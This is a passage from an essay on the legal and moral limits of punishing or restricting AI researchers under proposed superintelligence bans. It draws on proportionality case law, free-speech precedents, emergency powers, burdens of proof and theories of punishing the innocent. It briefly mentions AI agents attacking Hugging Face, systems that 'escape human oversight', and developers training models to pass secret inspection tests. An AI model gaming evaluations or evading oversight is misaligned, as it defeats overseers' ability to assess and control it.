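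The department also made it harder to charge researchers. National security specialists would supervise the cases and consider whether an omission was deliberate, whether it mattered to the funder and whether it affected national security. Researchers who voluntarily corrected their disclosures would usually avoid prosecution. If these rules had applied earlier, prosecutors would probably not have charged Chen.

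Some Republicans wanted the old programme back. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar one, but the Senate never voted on it. By June 2026 the initiative had not formally returned, though some lawyers thought it had returned in practice. *China Initiative 2.0* (Seth, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor whose firm defended Chen, describing a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with ties to China. Fisher sees only people who seek legal help, so his account is weak evidence of how many investigations there are.

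Most of these investigations had not led to charges, although agents had searched some people's homes and stopped others at the border. That may mean prosecutors have become more careful about whom they charge. But Xi, Hu and Chen cleared their names because prosecutors had to defend their accusations in court. A researcher who is searched but never charged may not learn what the agents suspected, and so cannot show that the suspicion was wrong.

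## What must the law require before a researcher is restricted or punished?

Unlike the prosecutors in the China Initiative, a minister who stops a researcher's work or freezes her bank account may never have to prove a crime in court. The researcher then depends on the general rules that limit how far a state may restrict anyone's rights.

### The proportionality test

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test made famous by *R v Oakes*, a 1986 Canadian case. Police in Ontario had found David Oakes with eight small vials of cannabis resin. The law then treated anyone who possessed a drug as a dealer unless they proved otherwise. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because having a small amount of a drug does not suggest that a person means to sell it.

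British judges later restated the test as four questions, which UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) sets out. In shortened form, they are:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have been enough?
4. Does the harm to the people affected outweigh the benefit that the measure itself will contribute?

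Suppose the government bars Ruth Pell, the hypothetical researcher with forbidden experiments on her computer, from all AI research for two years. Preventing a catastrophe is an important enough aim. The second question is also easy for the government because, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, Canadian courts ask only whether it is reasonable to suppose that a measure may further its goal.

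On the third question, the government must explain why it could not inspect Pell's computer or limit her access to chips instead. But it may choose from a range of reasonable options and need not accept one that works less well. The fourth question depends on how much risk she adds, so a two-year ban is hard to justify if rival teams will soon publish the same method. But laws rarely fail on the fourth question alone, and the Department of Justice Canada knows of only one that has done so in the Supreme Court of Canada.

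The government normally needs strong evidence to prove its case on the balance of probabilities. If the science is inconclusive, reason and logic may be enough. A government could therefore defend an AI law without waiting for a catastrophe, but it would have to explain its reasoning to a judge.

### How the same test gives different answers

In 2009 the British Treasury ordered financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court quashed the order by five votes to four in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The majority found it arbitrary to single out one bank when comparable banks posed the same risk. Lord Reed, who had formulated the four questions, applied them and voted to uphold the order.

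Pell could use the majority's argument if the state banned her and left equally dangerous researchers alone, but a more recent case would help the state. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Britain froze the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman with links to the Russian elite. The UK Supreme Court upheld the freeze by four votes to one in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). Ministers had to show only that the freeze made "some plausible contribution" to restraining Russia, and they could count the combined effect of all the sanctions. The majority also gave ministers a wide margin of judgement because they know more than judges about national security.

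Lord Leggatt disagreed because he thought judges abdicate their responsibility if they let the government decide whether its own restriction strikes a fair balance. Shvidler could not buy food with his own money without permission. REDRESS's *UK Supreme Court Ruling Affirms Government’s Sanctions Regime* reports that Lord Leggatt called the designation "Orwellian" and warned against guilt by association.

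If courts treated AI in the same way, the state might not have to show that Pell's own work mattered much. It could argue that banning her along with hundreds of others would reduce the risk. That is a reasonable defence of a general rule, but a poor reason to single out one person. Judges may also be stricter when a measure affects more than property. In *Bank Mellat*, Lord Sumption ranked business assets below personal liberty. A long work ban falls between the two. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Lithuania for barring former KGB officers from many private-sector jobs.

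### American levels of scrutiny

American judges usually begin by choosing how strictly to examine a law, depending on the right it limits and how it does so.

| Level | What the government must show | A rule that might face it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The rule might serve a legitimate interest | A licence to work on large models |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule is substantially related to an important interest | A limit on sharing software that applies whatever ideas it expresses |
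| Strict scrutiny | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | A ban on papers about a particular training method |

Courts might therefore review a work ban that ended Pell's career most leniently, and a ban on one of her papers most strictly. Jackson (2015), in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality*, describes a different principle, under which greater intrusions need stronger justifications, whichever right is affected. Its American supporters include the former Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer, according to Sigalet's *American Rights Jurisprudence Through Canadian Eyes*. The American system has an advantage in a crisis, because a judge who must apply strict scrutiny has less room to give way to a frightened government.

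### Code and papers as speech

In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and discuss it with other researchers. A federal court ruled in 1996 that Snuffle's source code, the version people read and write, was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the case is influential but not binding.

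Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, infer from such cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train AI, because engineers read and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect a model's weights, which people don't read as an argument. If so, a state could stop Pell from releasing a trained model more easily than it could stop her from explaining how she trained it. This is a problem for supporters of a research ban, who worry that people will still be able to use such an explanation after any limit on chips has ended.

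A government order that forbids publication in advance is a *prior restraint*, and American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing a prior restraint only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

Only one court has clearly approved such an order for scientific information. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear annihilation, after which nobody would have any rights. The government dropped the case about six months later, when a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information. No higher court ruled on the judge's reasoning, and nobody has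 shown that the letter helped anyone build a bomb.

Mark and Scher conclude that no clear precedent lets a government suppress research because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. They wrote before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack would help a government prove that agents can do damage, but the government would still have to show that a particular paper would surely cause damage immediately. It probably couldn't show this for a method that might contribute to a superintelligence in five years, even if the overall risk were high.

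Licensing is easier to defend. Mark and Scher say that a licensing law that affects speech must normally set clear standards, require prompt decisions and provide access to a court, and that the government must justify each refusal. They also point to a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court allowed a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes. The government didn't have to prove that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think this reasoning would cover models that could help someone make a biological weapon, but they think some judges may find loss of control too abstract.

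They also discuss classifying AI research the way American law classifies nuclear research, where some ideas are secret from the moment someone thinks of them. Under such a rule, Pell might commit an offence by telling a colleague about her own idea. Before she spoke, she would need a quick way to find out whether the idea was secret.

### Freedom of research

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". It also gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. Britain and China have ratified the treaty, but the United States has only signed it.

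The UN committee that monitors the covenant explained in General Comment 25 (2020) that, under the article, researchers should be free to choose their aims and methods, work with colleagues abroad, and leave a project that offends their conscience. A state may limit these freedoms by law for a legitimate purpose, but if several measures would work, it must choose the least restrictive. The committee also accepts precaution against harm that threatens human life or is serious and effectively irreversible, but warns that precaution should not prevent beneficial science.

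Under the comment, therefore, a careful ban on one dangerous kind of research could respect Article 15, but a ban on whatever officials later decide is dangerous probably could not. The comment also helps to protect an engineer who refuses to work on a project, but not one who stays on after his objection fails. General comments are not binding, and British judges do not apply the covenant directly, so arguments based on the comment would carry more weight in Parliament than in court.

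### Emergency powers

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers liberty, privacy, movement, expression and fair trials. Britain and the United States have ratified it, but China has not. Article 4 lets a state suspend some of these rights if it officially proclaims an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The state may do only what the situation strictly requires, must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion, and must notify the other members.

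| Rights a state may suspend if the conditions are met | Rights it may never suspend |
|---|---|
| Freedom from detention, within limits | Freedom from torture and slavery |
| Freedom of movement | Freedom from punishment for acts that were lawful at the time |
| Privacy | Freedom of thought, conscience and religion |
| Freedom of expression | The right to life |

So no emergency could justify punishing Pell for work she did before the ban. The committee that monitors this covenant added in 2001 that states must always respect the presumption of innocence and let detained people ask a court whether their detention is lawful.

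It's less clear whether the risk from AI counts as an emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain suspended part of the European Convention on Human Rights to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In the detainees' case, the European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that a state need not wait for disaster to strike, and accepted that an emergency could last for years. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years could rely on that ruling, but it would be hard to apply to a 1% chance spread over the rest of the century.

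The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency, but in 2004 it still ruled against the detention power by eight votes to one. British suspects posed a similar threat and remained free, so the government couldn't show that it needed to lock up foreign suspects. A law that detained only foreign AI researchers would face the same objection.

### Does "a broad range" of tasks give fair warning?

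People can obey a criminal law only if they can tell what it forbids. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, their American bill would ban any AI system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so.

The definition of superintelligence doesn't make clear which humans a model must outperform, or how many tasks make a broad range. A model might beat the average adult at contract law and lose to every good lawyer. Today's models already outdo most people at translation, programming and many written exams, so a prosecutor could argue that they are superintelligent, and a defence lawyer could reply that they still fail at ordinary office work. The reference to modification makes the definition even less clear, because a developer would have to guess what someone else could add to her model. The bill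 as introduced reportedly refers to "most" tasks, which is narrower but still requires a list of tasks to count.

The summary's definition also covers systems that could disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining" the American government. The meaning of "overthrowing" is fairly clear, but "undermining" might include flooding an election with convincing lies.

In *Johnson v United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges couldn't tell how to estimate the risk or how much was enough. A jury asked to apply "a broad range" would face similar problems. The ban would be less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge if prosecutors had to prove that the developer knew her system met the definition, but according to *Reason* the bill also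 punishes recklessness.

European judges are more tolerant of vague laws. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague for him to know what he could sell. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against him, partly because professionals can take legal advice. That reasoning applies less well to a doctoral student, who doesn't have an AI company's lawyers. Canadian courts also rarely find a law too vague to apply.

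ControlAI's British draft also has a vague definition of superintelligence, based on the damage an AI system could do. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines it differently, as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A hacking system that people could still control might meet the first definition but not the second. Since one campaign produced both, a developer can hardly rely on a common understanding of the word.

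The draft is clearer about improvements in "precursor skills", such as breaking into computers. An improvement counts if an expert would consider it meaningful on the evidence available at the time. The Home Secretary may also specify tests and thresholds, but the tests are not conclusive, so a result below the threshold wouldn't rule out prosecution. The draft also mistakenly ties the fines for failing to take the required precautions to an offence under section 13(7), when the offence is in section 13(9).

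Legislators could make it clearer what is illegal by banning training runs above a stated size, as the draft treaty does, or by naming the tests that a system must not pass. Companies might then build dangerous systems just below the limit. A regulator could reduce that problem by updating the tests and telling developers in advance whether a planned experiment is lawful. If it approved an experiment and later reversed that decision, it could order the developers to stop but not prosecute them for work already done.

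### Who has to prove what?

Under the British draft, an engineer who has contributed to someone else's offence bears what lawyers call a *reverse burden*. She escapes liability only if she can "show" that she did not mean to, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps.

Its effect depends on what "show" means. Under a *legal burden*, the accused must prove her defence on the balance of probabilities. Under an *evidential burden*, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. If a jury thinks it 40% likely that an engineer has a good defence, it must convict her under a legal burden but acquit her under an evidential one.

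In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a man collected a trunk at a Paris airport that turned out to contain 10 kilograms of cannabis, and French law presumed that he was smuggling. The European Court of Human Rights allowed this presumption but said that such presumptions must stay within reasonable limits, which depend on "the importance of what is at stake". In AI cases, this test could support either side, because a higher probability of catastrophe makes it more important to convict the guilty, while a possible life sentence makes it more important to protect the innocent. The South African judge Albie Sachs argued that protections for the accused matter more as a crime becomes more serious, because the pressure to convict someone also grows.

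British judges have looked closely at the offence and the penalty:

| Case | What the accused had to show | How the judges read the burden |
|---|---|---|
| *R v Lambert* (2001) | That he did not know his bag held drugs | Evidential; the maximum sentence was life |
| *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004) | That he was unlikely to drive while drunk in charge of a car | Legal; he knew his own plans, and the penalty was modest |
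| *Attorney General's Reference No 4 of 2002* (2004) | That he had taken no part in a terrorist group since the government banned it | Evidential; innocent people might be unable to prove it |

The draft looks more like *Lambert* than *Sheldrake*, because an individual could go to prison for life and a junior engineer might struggle to prove what she could not have known about a secret project. A court would therefore probably read "show" as an evidential burden. That would only partly solve the problem, because the prosecution could still defeat the defence by disproving any one of its three parts. An engineer who honestly misunderstood the project could face a life sentence if she had missed one reasonable precaution.

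The draft presumes that work connected with an improved precursor skill carries a substantial risk, and this presumption is harder to interpret. The draft allows "evidence to the contrary" for breaches of the required precautions, but the presumption of risk contains no such words, so a prosecutor could argue that the accused may not challenge it at all.

A presumption is fair only if the second fact usually follows from the first. Suppose that 200 projects in a year materially improve a model's hacking ability, and that four of them create a substantial risk of superintelligence. A presumption that every such project creates that risk would be wrong 98% of the time. It would be much more reasonable if half of the 200 projects did. Nobody knows the real share, which is a reason to require the prosecution to bring evidence about each project. At the very least, the accused should be able to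 rebut the presumption with her own evidence.

Parliament could avoid this argument by making it a crime merely to improve a model's hacking ability. In 2008, in a case about sex with a child, the House of Lords held that the presumption of innocence governs how the state proves an offence, not what the offence contains. Creating this simpler crime would be more honest, because Parliament would have to defend a ban on hacking research openly. A life sentence for it would also be hard to justify.

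### Sanctions lists and the UN ombudsperson

Governments have used counter-terrorism law to restrict people without convicting them. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people associated with al-Qaeda. The European Union froze his assets without showing him any evidence or giving him a hearing. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that this violated his rights, even though the order came from the UN.

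The European Commission then gave Kadi a summary of the reasons and kept his assets frozen. In December 2009 the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson to examine requests from people on the list. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless every member of the committee agrees to keep it or the committee refers the case to the Security Council. Most people whose cases the office has completed have left the list. Kadi left it in October 2012, after 11 years. The following year, the European court held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid factual basis.

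The UN ombudsperson made a real difference, but only for people on the sanctions list for al-Qaeda and, later, Islamic State. People on most other UN lists still have no independent reviewer. A coalition that enforced the AI treaty with visa bans or asset freezes would need one from the start. Otherwise, a researcher in one country could lose access to her money because of an accusation in another, with no independent reviewer to hear her challenge.

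In *Bank Mellat*, the UK Supreme Court set a simpler safeguard, holding by six votes to three that the target of an order should normally have a chance to respond before it takes effect, unless this would be impractical or defeat the order's purpose. This principle could apply to the British draft's suspension notices, which require no prior hearing. A warning might allow a developer to copy a dangerous model, so the minister could sometimes act first. That risk would justify making the developer wait a few days to reply, but not a year.

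### Control orders

After the House of Lords rejected the detention of foreign suspects, Parliament replaced it with *control orders* in 2005. The Home Secretary could impose a curfew, an electronic tag and limits on visitors, phones and travel. Between 2005 and 2011, 52 people were under these orders, a few for more than four years.

In 2007 the House of Lords ruled that an 18-hour curfew under a control order amounted to detention, so ministers had to use shorter ones. In 2011 Parliament replaced control orders with Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (TPIMs), which were milder and had a fixed time limit.

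| Period | What the minister needed | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Control orders, 2005–11 | Reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism | 12 months, renewable indefinitely |
| TPIMs from 2011 | Reasonable belief | Two years |
| TPIMs from 2015 | Belief on the balance of probabilities | Two years |
| TPIMs from 2021 | Reasonable belief | Five years |

Parliament strengthened the safeguards and then weakened them within ten years. A government that introduced an AI work ban with a two-year limit could not guarantee that a later government would keep the limit.

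Terrorism suspects have one protection that the British AI draft lacks. Except in urgent cases, the Home Secretary needs a judge's permission before imposing a TPIM, and a court then reviews it automatically. A developer who received a suspension notice would have to find a lawyer and bring a case herself. Someone who may have broken a research rule should arguably have at least as much protection as a suspected terrorist.

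### Secret evidence

Governments often refuse to reveal evidence that might expose an informant. In British cases about control orders and TPIMs, a *special advocate*, a lawyer with security clearance, sees the secret material and argues for the suspect. After that, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the suspect without permission. If an informant claims that Pell attended a meeting on 3 May, only Pell can say that she was in hospital that day, and the advocate may be unable to ask her.

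The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that detained suspects must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions. A few months later, the House of Lords applied the rule to control orders. The government withdrew some orders rather than disclose more. That may have protected valuable sources, or it may show that the orders were less necessary than ministers claimed.

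Secrecy can also be unnecessary. According to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, the Supreme Court decided in the first *Bank Mellat* case that it could hold a closed hearing, held one, and then concluded that the secret judgment made no difference to the outcome.

AI cases would raise a new version of the problem. Under the British draft, inspectors may test a developer's model without letting her observe, and the government may reveal only "high-level or aggregated conclusions". A developer who knew the test could train her model to pass it, which is a good reason for the secrecy. But if the result led to an emergency direction, she might learn only that her model was too good at hacking, and she could not tell whether the test was faulty. An independent expert could repeat the test and explain the main findings to her without revealing the questions.

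### Compensation for mistakes

The European Convention gives people a right to compensation for unlawful detention, but the sums can be small. The Strasbourg court gave the foreign suspects between €1,700 and €3,900 each, although Britain had held some of them for more than three years. It kept the awards low because Britain had acted in good faith in an emergency.

People wrongly convicted in England and Wales also struggle to get compensation. Since 2014 they have had to use new evidence to prove their innocence beyond reasonable doubt, which many people whose convictions are overturned cannot do. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the rule in 2024.

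The gap matters even more when the state acts lawfully against someone blameless. British law generally gives no compensation for losses caused by lawful government action unless Parliament provides it. Parliament has done so for farmers whose healthy animals the government slaughters to stop foot-and-mouth disease. A developer who obeys every rule and then receives an emergency direction is in much the same position. Compensating her would also make ministers consider what the order costs.

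### A checklist for individual measures

The table shows how these requirements apply to the two kinds of order in the British draft. A higher probability of catastrophe may justify a stronger measure, but it gives the state no reason to leave a mistake uncorrected or refuse compensation to a blameless person.

| Question | Suspension notice | Emergency direction |
|---|---|---|
| Can a person tell in advance what will lead to the measure? | Partly; being "likely" to break the law is enough | No; it can reach people who obey every rule |
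| Does restricting this person reduce the risk, given what others will do? | The minister need not consider what others will do | The same |
| Has the state considered milder options? | Not required | Required |
| Do people who pose the same risk get the same treatment? | Not required by the draft | The same |
| Does the measure leave lawful speech and research alone? | No specific protection | The minister must consider the effect on lawful activities |
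| If it is a punishment, has the state proved the offence and the person's fault? | It is not a punishment, but defying it is a crime | The same |
| Can the person respond before the measure starts, or within days? | No hearing in the draft | The same |
| Does the person learn enough of the evidence to answer it? | The notice must state its grounds | The direction must also state the evidence or assessment |
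| Does a judge examine the facts without the person having to sue? | No | No |
| Is there a final end date? | The notice sets a period, with no maximum | Six months, renewable without limit |
| Does a blameless person receive compensation? | No | No |

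## Could a state ever knowingly accept that innocent researchers will be punished?

Courts make mistakes, so a state that punishes people for forbidden research will eventually punish innocent people. Legislators know this when they vote for the law. Whether they may accept it depends on what the state knows about each person and what it does to them.

Suppose a treaty bans research into AI systems that design their own successors. Investigators intercept messages in which someone explains a banned method to a secret project that the investigators cannot find. One of five former colleagues wrote the messages and acted alone, but the evidence fits all five equally well. Leah Brandt, one of the five, is innocent. The state could respond in four ways.

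| Response | What the state knows |
|---|---|
| Convict Brandt after finding proof that she is innocent | That it is punishing an innocent person, and who she is |
| Try all five under the ordinary rules | That courts holding many such trials sometimes convict innocent people |
| Lower the standard of proof until a 20% chance of guilt is enough, and convict all five | That four of the five are innocent, but not which four |
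| Bar all five from AI research without calling any of them guilty | That four of the five are innocent, but not which four |

An argument for one response may not support another. For example, the fact that every legal system makes mistakes does not excuse framing Brandt.

### Convicting someone the state knows to be innocent

Suppose hospital records show that Brandt was under anaesthetic when two of the messages were sent. Only a few officials have seen the records. The public already believes Brandt is guilty, and another member of the treaty threatens to leave and restart its own research unless a court convicts somebody within a month, so convicting her might save the treaty.

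In a famous example by the philosopher H. J. McCloskey, a sheriff can prevent deadly riots only by framing an innocent man. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, so they seem bound to say that the sheriff should frame him. *Problem of Punishing Innocent* (2011) presents this as an argument against utilitarianism: if the theory is true, punishing an innocent person could be right, but it is never right, so the theory is false.

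In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) answered an earlier version of this objection by asking who would have the authority to frame anyone. Legislators ask which penalties will benefit society, while judges ask whether a particular person broke the law. A utilitarian can therefore defend the whole institution by its benefits and still want judges to convict only the guilty. To defend framing, a utilitarian would have to defend an institution, which Rawls calls "telishment", that gives officials the power to do it. In his example, senior judges, the chief of police, the justice minister and a committee of legislators may together arrange an innocent person's conviction during a wave of crimes like the one charged.

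Rawls thinks telishment would serve no useful purpose, because people couldn't tell whether a convict was guilty and would wonder whether they might be next. He compares punishment to a price system, which has little point if prices change at random. Suppose 30% of researchers who break the ban go to prison, and almost none of those who obey it. Obeying then cuts a researcher's risk of prison by about 30 percentage points. If she comes to believe that the state also frames 10% of those who obey, obeying cuts her risk by only about 20 points. To convict Brandt, officials would also have to hide or forge records. If anyone found out, every guilty defendant could claim that the logs in their case were forged.

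Critics reply that utilitarian officials would keep the practice secret. Binder and Smith, in *Framed*, found that Jeremy Bentham and other early utilitarians clearly opposed punishing the innocent, but Bentham's principle might still imply something he would have disliked. McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, argued that utilitarians do no better by judging general rules instead of single acts. A rule that allowed framing innocent people only in secret, and only to prevent a catastrophe, might have better results than a rule that never allowed it. Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, objected that such examples are often fanciful, and that a moral theory that never disagreed with common opinion could not criticise it.

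In *A Matter of Principle* (1985), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubts that anyone knows enough to say that framing people always has worse results in the long run. He suspects that utilitarians who say so feel sure that framing is wrong and infer that its consequences must be bad. In Brandt's case the consequences probably would be bad, since several officials, the hospital and the real author all know that she is innocent. But this protects her only as long as officials think the risk of exposure outweighs the value of the treaty, so her protection weakens as they judge catastrophe more likely.

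Retributivists think that only wrongdoing can justify punishment, so they give innocent researchers firmer protection. As Bystranowski explains in *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent*, they forbid the state to punish anyone it knows to be innocent, whatever the benefit.

In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) accepted that consequences can affect whether some acts are unjust. Seizing a man's machine, for instance, might be just if it could divert a flood. But she held that if a court knows a man did not commit the crime, no consequence can make it just to punish him, and she refused to debate the point. She wrote that anyone who thinks in advance that this is open to question shows "a corrupt mind", though someone who wavers in a real crisis is only giving in to normal temptation.

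When Anscombe presented the paper, someone raised a case much like Brandt's, in which a government must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen-bomb war. She replied that it would be strange to expect peace from people who made such a demand. She also objected to limiting the government to two options, since it might pretend to comply and arrange for the man to escape. In Brandt's case, the state could show the other government the hospital records or let its inspectors join the investigation. These alternatives do not settle what the state should do if everything else fails, but officials who have ruled out framing Brandt will look harder for them.

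Anscombe's examples of judicial injustice include a law that "deems" something true when everyone admits it is false. The British draft's presumption of substantial risk comes close to this. If ministers knew that most work on precursor skills was safe, and judges did not let the accused challenge the presumption, people could go to prison for life because of a claim the state itself thought was probably untrue.

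### Mistakes in a fair system

An absolute ban on punishing the innocent might seem to rule out criminal courts, since a state that convicts enough people can be almost sure that some of them are innocent. Defenders of the ban could say that it applies only when the doubt about a person's guilt is above some limit. But Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, points out that any such limit seems arbitrary. The limit also doesn't explain why many convictions are acceptable together when at least one is almost certainly unjust.

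Dworkin calls the suffering and loss of liberty that punishment causes *bare harm*, which falls on guilty and innocent people alike. An innocent person also suffers *moral harm*, the injury of unjust treatment, even if nobody ever discovers the injustice. If a state executes a sick old man for a treason he did not commit, the bare harm may be small, but the moral harm is very great.

He then imagines a society that never frames anyone but designs its trials by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He finds this inconsistent, because a society that absolutely forbids framing must think that moral harm matters, yet it ignores that harm when deciding how many mistaken convictions to risk. But nobody demands the most accurate trials possible. Juries of 25 might make slightly fewer mistakes than juries of 12, but most people would accept the extra errors to save time and money.

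Dworkin argues that framing an innocent person is worse than convicting one by honest mistake, because a government must not deliberately expose one citizen to a much greater risk of moral harm than others. Once a government has adopted trial rules that are fair to everyone, applying them to Brandt involves no new decision against her, but framing her does, even if officials choose their victim by lot.

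Dworkin concludes that accused people have a right to trial rules that give moral harm its proper weight, and a right to have that weight be consistent with the rest of the law. The second right gives a strong objection to lowering the standard of proof only for AI offences. A wrongful life sentence does as much moral harm to a researcher as to a man accused of murder, so the state should have to prove its case against her just as thoroughly. Weaker proof could still be enough for a short suspension.

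Dworkin argues that voters may decide how much to spend on accurate verdicts if they all run roughly the same risk of a wrongful conviction. A ban on AI research does not meet this condition, because it protects everyone but exposes only researchers to that risk. Still, he does not object to every difference in risk. If the state wrongly convicted five of 50,000 researchers in a decade, each would face a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is probably acceptable on his account, but the law would be seriously unfair if most of that risk fell on researchers of Chinese descent.

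### When the guilty go free

Acquitting a guilty person can also harm innocent people, because the person may offend again. Laudan (2018), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, argues that the present standard of proof causes more suffering this way than it prevents. He estimates that a guilty repeat offender who goes free will commit 1.2 serious crimes in the three years he would otherwise have spent in prison. He counts a wrongful conviction as 2.2 harms, because it harms the innocent prisoner and leaves the real criminal free to commit another 1.2 crimes.

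Laudan puts these figures into Kaplan's cost-based formula, which divides the harm of a wrongful conviction by the combined harm of a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal. For repeat offenders, this gives a standard of proof of 2.2 ÷ 3.4, or 65%. First-time offenders are about a third as likely to offend again, so the harm of wrongly acquitting one is 0.4, and the standard rises to about 85%. Laudan considers that close enough to proof beyond reasonable doubt to keep the existing rule for them. Few AI researchers have a criminal record, so most would keep their present protection under his proposal.

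Suppose whoever wrote the messages raises the chance of extinction by one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths. If a court convicts the wrong person and the police stop looking, the writer stays free, so Laudan's comparison must count those 8,000 deaths as a harm of wrongful conviction as well as of wrongful acquittal. The standard of proof then comes out just above 50%, and it can't fall below 50% however dangerous the writer is. But if the court doubts that anyone broke the law at all, a wrongful conviction leaves no criminal at large. Its only harm is the punishment of an innocent person, so a tiny chance of guilt is enough to convict.

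The formula also fails to protect Brandt if the state convicts all five suspects together. The author would then certainly be in prison, and four wrongful convictions look small compared with 8,000 lives. Laudan does not propose collective punishment, but counting harms gives no reason to reject it when the stakes are this high, whereas Dworkin's account does.

*The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* challenges the case for a high standard of proof, arguing that favouring the accused helps innocent defendants less than people assume and might even leave them worse off. For example, people who trust the courts to filter out the innocent may take less interest in prisoners who say they are innocent. Even if the argument is right, it is at least as good a reason to improve appeals and reviews as to lower the standard of proof.

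### Who must be able to accept the risk?

Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anybody affected by a rule could reasonably reject it. They disagree about whether to ask this before or after anyone knows whom the rule will harm.

Under the *ex ante* version, each researcher considers the rule in advance, when her risk of being wrongly imprisoned for ten years is 1 in 10,000. If she thinks ten years in prison is a fifth as bad as death, she gains from the ban as long as it cuts her chance of dying in a catastrophe by more than 1 in 50,000. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% will therefore support the ban if it removes more than 1/5,000 of that risk, while one who puts it at 0.1% will want the ban to remove more than 1/50.

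Under the *ex post* version, people imagine the researcher already in her cell and ask whether anyone has a stronger complaint than hers. If the ban prevented a catastrophe, the people who would have died without it have a stronger one. If no catastrophe was coming, she has the strongest complaint, because she lost ten years for nothing. Since nobody will know which is true, this version is hard to apply to AI. It also seems too strict, because it could forbid building a bridge that benefits millions if one worker was almost certain to die building it.

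The ex ante version can be too permissive. Before the draw, every researcher might expect to gain from a policy of framing one of them, chosen by lot, whenever the treaty was about to collapse. Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante version, avoids this problem by requiring the state to justify each step when it takes it. If the lot fell on Brandt, officials could not justify to her the decision to frame her.

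Frick's requirement also counts against the 20% standard of proof. Before the investigation, any of 50,000 researchers might have become a suspect, and the risk to each was small. Once investigators have narrowed the list to five, the standard makes it certain that four innocent people will go to prison. It seems reasonable to judge general trial rules by the risk they impose in advance, but to judge decisions the state makes after naming its suspects by their effects on those suspects.

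### Can a catastrophe override the right?

Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, but many make an exception for catastrophes. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) examines a well-known version of this view, *threshold deontology*, which the legal philosopher Michael Moore defends. On this view, nobody may kill or torture one innocent person to save two or three others, but doing so becomes permissible if enough lives are at stake.

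Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If 1,000 lives are enough, it is hard to explain why 999 are not. A precise threshold would also have the absurd result that an official with 999 lives at stake could make torture permissible by endangering one more person.

A common reply is that a boundary can be vague and still matter. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but heaps exist. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a volume edited by Heidi Hurd, responds that the force of Alexander's charge depends on a more basic question about deontology. For example, if consequences counted for nothing below the threshold, it would be strange for them to count above it. But they may always count and only outweigh the prohibition when they are serious enough, which explains why there is a threshold but not where it is.

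Human extinction would exceed any plausible threshold, so a threshold deontologist could in principle accept framing Brandt to prevent it. But framing her could help only by keeping the other government in the treaty, since it would not stop the author of the messages. Officials would have to be confident that the government's departure would lead to extinction, that her conviction would prevent it from leaving, and that nothing else would.

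Convicting all five suspects would stop the author. Whether that passes the threshold depends on how much danger the author adds, which experts dispute.

| Extinction risk the author adds | Expected deaths | Above a threshold of 1,000 lives? | Above a threshold of 1 million lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.008 | No | No |
| One in a million | 8,000 | Yes | No |
| One in a thousand | 8 million | Yes | Yes |

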